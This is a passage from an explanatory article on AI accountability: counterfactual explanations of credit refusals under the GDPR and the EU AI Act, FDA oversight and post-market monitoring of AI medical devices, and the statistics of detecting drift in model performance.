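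Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply with the law by sending figures that its customers cannot use. He wants lenders to justify a refusal as a judge would, by giving the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and the reasoning that connects them. He thinks a bank should not justify a refusal merely by citing a credit score, just as a judge who relies on an expert cannot merely write that the expert has decided.

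This would give customers reasons they can dispute. But Górski deliberately separates the justification from how the model reached its result, so a bank could write a convincing justification that has little to do with the score. The insulin study showed that experts may approve of reasons whether or not the model used them. Under the ruling, a justification could therefore add to an account of the actual calculation but not replace it.

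### The nearest change that leads to approval

The Court suggested showing how different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the idea in a law journal in 2018, according to the blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

Finding one is an optimisation problem. Let x be the applicant's data, f the scoring formula, t the threshold for approval and d a measure of distance. The software looks for the x′ that solves

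minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = 3I − 4D

where I is monthly income in hundreds of euros and D is existing debt in thousands of euros. The lender approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns €1,800 and owes €4,000 scores 3 × 18 − 4 × 4 = 38, which is 12 points short.

On a graph of income against debt, the approved applicants lie on one side of a straight line. The shortest path to that line meets it at a right angle, so I rises by 3 for every 4 that D falls. Each step of that size adds 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 points, so the applicant needs 12/25 = 0.48 of a step, which is €144 more income and €1,920 less debt.

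| Route to 50 points | Income | Debt | Straight-line distance | Sum of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change both | €1,944 | €2,080 | 2.4 | 3.36 |
| Reduce debt only | €1,800 | €1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Raise income only | €2,200 | €4,000 | 4 | 4 |

All three answers are true, and there are infinitely many others along the line. Which one is "nearest" depends on how the lender measures distance. Changing both income and debt is nearest by straight-line distance, but reducing debt alone is nearest if the lender adds the two changes together. Both measures also treat €100 of monthly income as equal to €1,000 of debt, which is a judgement about how easily people can change each rather than a fact about credit risk. Some counterfactuals are useless as advice, such as Górski's example of telling an applicant that the bank would have approved them if they were 50 or younger. That answer could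 still help the applicant argue that the model discriminates by age.

Counterfactuals can also reveal trade secrets. Two points determine a line, so anyone with two rows of the table could work out this lender's entire approval rule. Reconstructing a real score with dozens of variables would take many more counterfactuals, but a competitor could collect them from many customers.

### Evidence that a refusal was wrong

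A counterfactual helps someone who accepts the refusal and wants to qualify next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that it is much less useful as evidence that the refusal was a mistake. A customer may object that a tiny change in income would have led to approval. If two nearly identical people should get the same answer, then the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal.

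Freiesleben and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The simplest is evidence that the lender used wrong data. If the applicant in the example really owed €1,000 when the lender recorded €4,000, the true score was 50 and the lender should have approved the loan. Another is evidence of relevant facts that the model ignores, which can outweigh its prediction.

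The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains ten models on the same data, varying only arbitrary settings, and all ten are about equally accurate. Four would approve the applicant and six would refuse. Whichever decision the applicant's data support, at least four of the models are wrong about this applicant. If the lender picked one of the ten at random, it had at least a 40% chance of picking one that is wrong about this applicant.

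Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some legal rights to such evidence. They also propose letting customers run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. That would give people like CK a partial check on an explanation, and the Court did not provide such a check. But a lender has little incentive to publish evidence that its models disagree, and the ruling does not mention such evidence.

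### Explaining a model that no longer runs

Suppose the applicant chooses the second route and spends a year reducing the debt to €1,000. Meanwhile, more borrowers with debts have defaulted, so the lender has retrained its model. The threshold is still 50, but the formula is now

score = 3I − 5D

The applicant scores 49 and is refused again. Changing both income and debt would have scored 47.9, and raising income alone 46, so those routes would have failed too. The nearest counterfactual lies exactly on the approval threshold, so even a slight change in the model can invalidate it. The lender could have added a safety margin by aiming for 53 points under the old formula. With a debt of €250, the applicant would then have passed under the new formula (52.75), but raising income alone to €2,300 would still have failed (49). Alternatively, the lender could honour its old answer for a fixed period,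 but it would then make some loans it now considers too risky.

Retraining also makes it easy to explain a past decision using the wrong model. If the software calculates its explanation from the new formula, it reports that the original applicant scored 34 instead of 38 and needed to reduce debt by €3,200 instead of €3,000. Those figures are correct only for the current model. The applicant can use them to apply again, but needs the old model's figures to contest the refusal. The right to learn what the lender "actually applied" covers the old model.

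Companies therefore need version records, although the judgment does not mention them. For each decision, the record must include the model's weights, the threshold, that day's data, the score, and the software that produced any explanation. These records may be needed years later, since more than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the European ruling. The Vienna expert could compare a year of scores only if Dun & Bradstreet had recorded which calculation rule produced each one. Two companies may hold different parts of the record, because an agency knows its formula but may not know the score at which its client refuses a customer.

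A version record can establish what the model did, but lenders need monitoring to find out how well it performed at the time. They learn whether approved customers repay, but not whether the people they refused would have repaid. To measure wrongful refusals, a lender would have to approve a small random sample of applicants below the threshold and accept some losses. If this showed that a past version had been too harsh, the lender could use the records to identify the people it had refused.

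### Duties under the AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to individuals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates the companies that build AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and certain AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

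| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Provider | Give deployers the information they need to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that the deployer's staff can understand, override and stop it | Same as Article 13 |
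| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan | 2 August 2026 |
| 86, explanation of decisions | Deployer | Explain to an affected person the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later dates when it amended the Act in July 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, the one on quality management.

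Articles 72 and 86 have little practical effect yet, although the amendment did not postpone them. Both depend on the definition of a high-risk system, and most of the rules on that definition do not apply until the later dates. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers almost every credit model in use today. The August 2030 deadline for OxRec covers all older systems intended for public authorities.

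Monitoring may also vary between providers because the amendment dropped a plan for a compulsory template. The European Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary one. The Act's log-retention rules are a weak substitute for version records, because the minimum time companies must keep a system's automatic logs is six months, far less than CK's dispute took.

Article 86 does not prescribe an explanation method. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, among the best for this article, partly because of its faithfulness. However, Shapley values do not show an applicant what to change. If the average applicant earns €2,200 and owes €2,000, the Shapley values under the first formula are −12 points for the refused applicant's income and −8 for the debt. Income lowered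 the score more, but reducing the debt would require a smaller change to gain approval, by either measure in the table.

Credit customers may not be able to use Article 86, because it applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scores, since the Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers a right to an explanation. That directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles. It also entitles borrowers to human intervention and a review of the decision, and it applies when automated processing was "involved" in the assessment, even if a machine did not decide alone. A phone contract like CK's is probably not a credit agreement, so customers like her would still depend on the GDPR.

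The exemption for older systems is awkward to apply to retraining. If training a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design, a lender that retrains to keep its model accurate takes on all the new duties, which it could avoid by letting the model go out of date. If retraining does not count, a lender could replace every weight in the model and remain exempt.

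## American oversight of medical AI after approval

American law addresses the problem of retraining more directly, at least for medical devices. A maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices may be sold in the United States, to approve future updates in advance. But the FDA knows much less about how well these devices work once hospitals are using them.

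### Clearance by comparison

Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, safety and effectiveness to one already on sale, called the predicate. The maker does not have to show that patients fare any better. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices listed up to 2023, of which 668 (96.7%) took this route. Another 20 went through De Novo, a procedure for new kinds of device in which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate. Three went through premarket approval, the strictest route. Randomised trials were reported for only six of the 691 devices.

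Performance can decline over a chain of comparisons even if every device passes. Suppose FDA accepted any detector whose sensitivity was no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. If four successive detectors each fell the full two points below their predicates, sensitivity would drop from 90% to 82%. This is a worst case, because FDA can ask for performance data.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for clinical evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

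| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested mainly on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

The review describes all 34 trials as prospective, although its breakdown lists four as retrospective. The main result in 28 of the 34 trials was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

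These counts are probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device, so they would usually have missed a trial that began later. Some devices, such as software that sharpens a scan, may not need a trial that measures deaths. But even if ten times as many devices had undergone such trials, the share would be only about 2%.

### What FDA learns after a sale

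Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA, which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE. Recalls also provide information about device problems. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices that found 6% had been recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. FDA can also order a maker to collect data on a device under Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. However, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) says the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

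Incident reports work well for faults that people notice, such as a machine that stops. A drop in sensitivity is harder to notice because a missed tumour looks like a normal result until the patient falls ill, and by then nobody may suspect the software. Reports also do not show how many scans a device has read so, as with Waymo's school bus incidents, nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

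ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, began asking for reports of AI errors in 2026 because healthcare had no central system for tracking them. In its survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality or safety, 31% said they had come across an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong, and another 35% were unsure. The survey covered note-taking software and chatbots as well as medical devices, so the 31% is not an error rate for FDA-cleared devices. The share who were unsure is more informative, because hospitals would expect these people to know about AI errors.

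### Changes approved in advance

A significant change to a cleared model normally requires a new submission, and makers of early AI products seldom filed one. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* identified 69 AI products for finding or triaging disease on medical images. By June 2022, makers had resubmitted only eight with improvements.

A predetermined change control plan avoids the new submission. It lets a maker obtain permission in advance for certain changes, such as retraining, as Medical Device Network (2025) reports. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. A plan for software that finds lung tumours might look like this:

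| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining on images from new scanners, up to four times a year |
| What must stay the same | Purpose, patient group and type of scan |
| Test | 1,000 scans that the maker never uses for training |
| Limits | Sensitivity of at least 0.90, specificity of at least 0.85, and no age group more than three points worse than before |
| If the new version fails | Hospitals keep the old one |

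A retrained model with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.87 could go to hospitals immediately if no age group had lost more than three points. A model with a sensitivity of 0.89 could not, and a version for children could not either, because children are a different patient group.

The test scans will become outdated, so a model could keep passing while hospitals buy scanners that the test set does not include. A maker could also train 20 versions and release the one that happened to score best on the same 1,000 scans. A plan permits updates without necessarily requiring the maker to find out when one is needed. If a hospital's patients change and nobody retrains the model, the limits in the table never apply.

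Hospitals also need to know which version of a model they are running. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that shows doctors a model's output only if the model has an up-to-date label. The label lists the model's intended patients, known failures, accuracy by subgroup and last validation date. Each new version gets a new label, which would let an investigator look up what the hospital knew about the model on a given day.

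### A request for comment and a contract

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked hospitals, companies and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which measures they use, where their data come from, what prompts them to look more closely and what they do when performance falls. It acknowledged that makers test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions change. The agency stressed that the request was not guidance and did not propose a change in policy.

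Device makers' groups answered that FDA's existing controls were sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to have new monitoring duties, ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on the risk, MedTech Dive reports. Each position would spare the group's own members most of the extra work.

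The FDA has since hired ECRI to develop a way to track AI devices in hospitals. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract on 18 November 2026 without giving its value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) adds that an advisory group of hospitals will take part, that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and that the results will appear on public dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so the first results will take some time. Yesil puts the number of authorised AI devices at more than 1,600.

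Much of this activity creates no legal duties.

| | Binding? |
|---|---|
| Clearance before sale, and reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Yes, for makers |
| The limits in an authorised change plan | Yes, for the maker that requested it |
| A Section 522 order to collect data | Yes, once FDA issues it |
| FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software | No |
| FDA's 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life | No, and the final version will not be either |
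| The 2025 request for comment | No |
| ECRI's project | No, hospitals choose whether to join |

None of the binding rules requires every maker to measure its device's accuracy after sale. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the draft guidance on managing AI devices is among FDA's top priorities for the year ending September 2027.

### Explanation as a way out of the device rules

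In American law, an explanation can help decide whether software counts as a medical device at all. Since 2016, decision-support software has been exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses and laboratory results.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
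4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them.

The first condition excludes all software that reads scans, however well it explains its results. For other software, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by listing the inputs, describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and showing relevant patient information, noting any that is missing. These recommendations apply even to complex or proprietary software.

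Two of FDA's examples show how it decides whether a program is a device. One program suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match published guidelines, so it can be exempt. Another suggests what to do after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's written report and the rest of the patient's record. Its maker discloses the program's purpose and the size of its training data, and the doctor has time to think. But the doctor cannot see which inputs the program uses or which of them most influenced its advice, so FDA treats it as a device.

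FDA counts software that gives urgent advice as a device, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. This includes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, a description that fits the Epic models. FDA adds that time pressure worsens automation bias, its term for over-reliance on software.

The 2026 guidance is looser in one respect, which is that FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, this policy can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test. If the program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a device. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the change as part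 of a more hands-off approach that lets more products go on sale without FDA review. National Law Review cautions that "time-critical" could describe much of medicine, so makers who rely on the exemption still run a risk.

A common objection is that the doctor's review may be nominal. Schabacker argues that requiring a clinician to look at an AI-read X-ray gives little protection if nobody checks how often clinicians catch serious errors. The exemption does not cover X-ray software, but the argument applies equally to written advice. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians followed a faulty model even when they could see what its output was based on. The legal test concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible. FDA says only that some developers may need usability tests, and it does not recommend testing whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

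The exemption makes sense for the kidney program, because a doctor can check the match against the guidelines, much as the factory workers could check a circuit board. It is harder to defend for a model trained on patient records, because a doctor may know all of the model's inputs and still be unable to tell whether it weighed them correctly.

Exempt software also needs no clearance and is not subject to malfunction reports or FDA recalls. A maker can therefore use an explanation to avoid the few existing monitoring duties, and no one then has a duty to FDA to notice if the software becomes less accurate. Former FDA head Scott Gottlieb sees another gap in the oversight of models that academic hospitals build for themselves, and he wants Congress to create separate rules for them, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

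### How many labels a monitor needs

Suppose a device finds 90% of the tumours on a set of scans when a hospital buys it, and the hospital wants to know if that figure falls to 80%. The number of confirmed tumours it needs is approximately

n = [ z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the original sensitivity (0.90) and p₁ the lower one (0.80). Setting z_α to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z_β to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

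n = (1.645 × 0.30 + 0.842 × 0.40)² / 0.10² ≈ 69

If 2% of scans show a tumour, the hospital has to label about 69 / 0.02 = 3,450 scans to find 69 tumours. Detecting a smaller decline in performance requires labelling far more scans.

| Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to | Confirmed tumours needed | Labelled scans at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 69 | 3,450 |
| 0.85 | 253 | 12,650 |

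A hospital that does 100 of these scans a day would collect 3,450 in about five weeks, and one that does 20 a day would need nearly six months. A radiologist who spent three minutes on each scan would need about 170 hours to label all 3,450. Even the busier hospital would need almost a year to detect the same fall in a group that makes up a tenth of patients.

Checking only the scans that the device flags would not reveal the tumours it misses, which are all among the unflagged scans. With a specificity of 0.90, the device would flag about 400 of the 3,450 scans, a manageable number to check, and leave 3,050 unflagged. If sensitivity fell to 0.80, missed tumours would double from about 7 to 14, but the share of correct alerts would fall only from 15.5% to 14.0%, a change that staff who looked only at alerts would hardly notice.

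Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. A hospital that runs it every month on new scans, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. A stricter limit would lower that chance but would require still more labels.

The best argument for a national project like ECRI's is that it can pool data. Fifty hospitals that each did 20 scans a day would reach 3,450 scans in four days, fast enough to catch a bad software update. However, a local fault can be hard to see in pooled figures. If a new scanner caused sensitivity to fall from 0.90 to 0.50 at one of the fifty hospitals, the overall figure would drop only to 0.892.

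### Accuracy figures and input statistics

Because labels are expensive, researchers have tested whether statistics on the images themselves can reveal a problem. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. A model checked each image for 14 findings. The researchers tracked the model's AUROC and also ran a test that needed no labels. For this test, a neural network condensed each image into 512 numbers, to which the researchers appended the model's 14 outputs. They then compared older and newer images using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of data differ in shape and spread as well as in average.

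When covid arrived in 2020, AUROC hardly moved, but the label-free test detected the change in the data after a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy figures are a poor indicator of whether the data have drifted.

The AUROC may have stayed stable because the model worked well on the new patients, or because the labels did not capture the problem. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and covid was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC cannot show that the model was safe for covid patients.

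The label-free test also detected some changes more easily than others. In simulations comparing two sets of 4,000 images, it detected a change when the researchers replaced 5% of a sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. It detected an increase in the share of men only when they replaced 40%, and with 500 images it missed even larger increases. A small hospital might need months to collect enough images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* reports success with 100 images a day, but on much more obvious changes, such as a switch from adults' X-rays to children's.

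Kore and colleagues also point out that input statistics can show when the sample used to measure accuracy no longer represents the patients. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital labels cases from 90 men and 10 women each month because its patients were once 90% men. If the proportions reverse, the accuracy measured on the monthly sample will still be about 91%, while the accuracy across all patients will have dropped to about 81%.

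In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) later tested whether such alarms indicate harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring, rotating or darkening them, and ran two models on the altered images. A monitor of the models' internal values raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%.

The researchers then changed the internal values in a way that could not affect the outputs. If a model's score is h₁ + h₂, for example, adding 5 to h₁ and subtracting 5 from h₂ leaves the score the same. The monitor of internal values raised a false alarm in all six of these tests, while the monitor of outputs raised none.

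No single statistic predicted every kind of harm. A shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much worse the probabilities had become, with about half the error of a simple guess based on other types of alteration. But it predicted falls in AUROC less accurately than the same kind of guess, and for these the internal values did better. The alterations were artificial, and both models had an AUROC below the researchers' minimum of 0.75. Two better models later gave the same result for harmless changes.

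The experiments support using input alarms to decide when to label more scans, as Kore and colleagues suggest, but not as proof that a device has become worse. A hospital would still need to label a random sample regularly, because neither input statistics nor attribution monitoring can detect pure concept drift. FDA's own scientists are working on tools that detect changes in inputs, monitor outputs and help find the cause, according to FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*.

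### Who pays and who can switch a device off

No general American rule determines who pays for labels. Unless FDA has ordered a maker to collect data, whoever wants the data pays for it, often the hospital. A hospital can also stop using a device, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts in 2020. This is faster than a recall, which the maker can start on its own and FDA can order if the device is likely to cause serious harm or death. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before they buy a device, who has the authority to act. Health Data Management adds that this authority covers overriding a single output, suspending the device across a unit and putting it back into service. Britain and the European Union give makers more of the responsibility. Since June 2025, British rules have required makers to follow a surveillance plan for the devices they sell, and EU device law has a similar requirement.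 EU law also doesn't exempt diagnostic or treatment software just because a doctor can review its reasoning. But neither system sets a number of labelled cases, so a maker could comply and still have too few to notice a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80. Britain's health service can also limit the use of a product while evidence is still weak. In December 2026, Yesil's website reported draft guidance that would restrict five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial.
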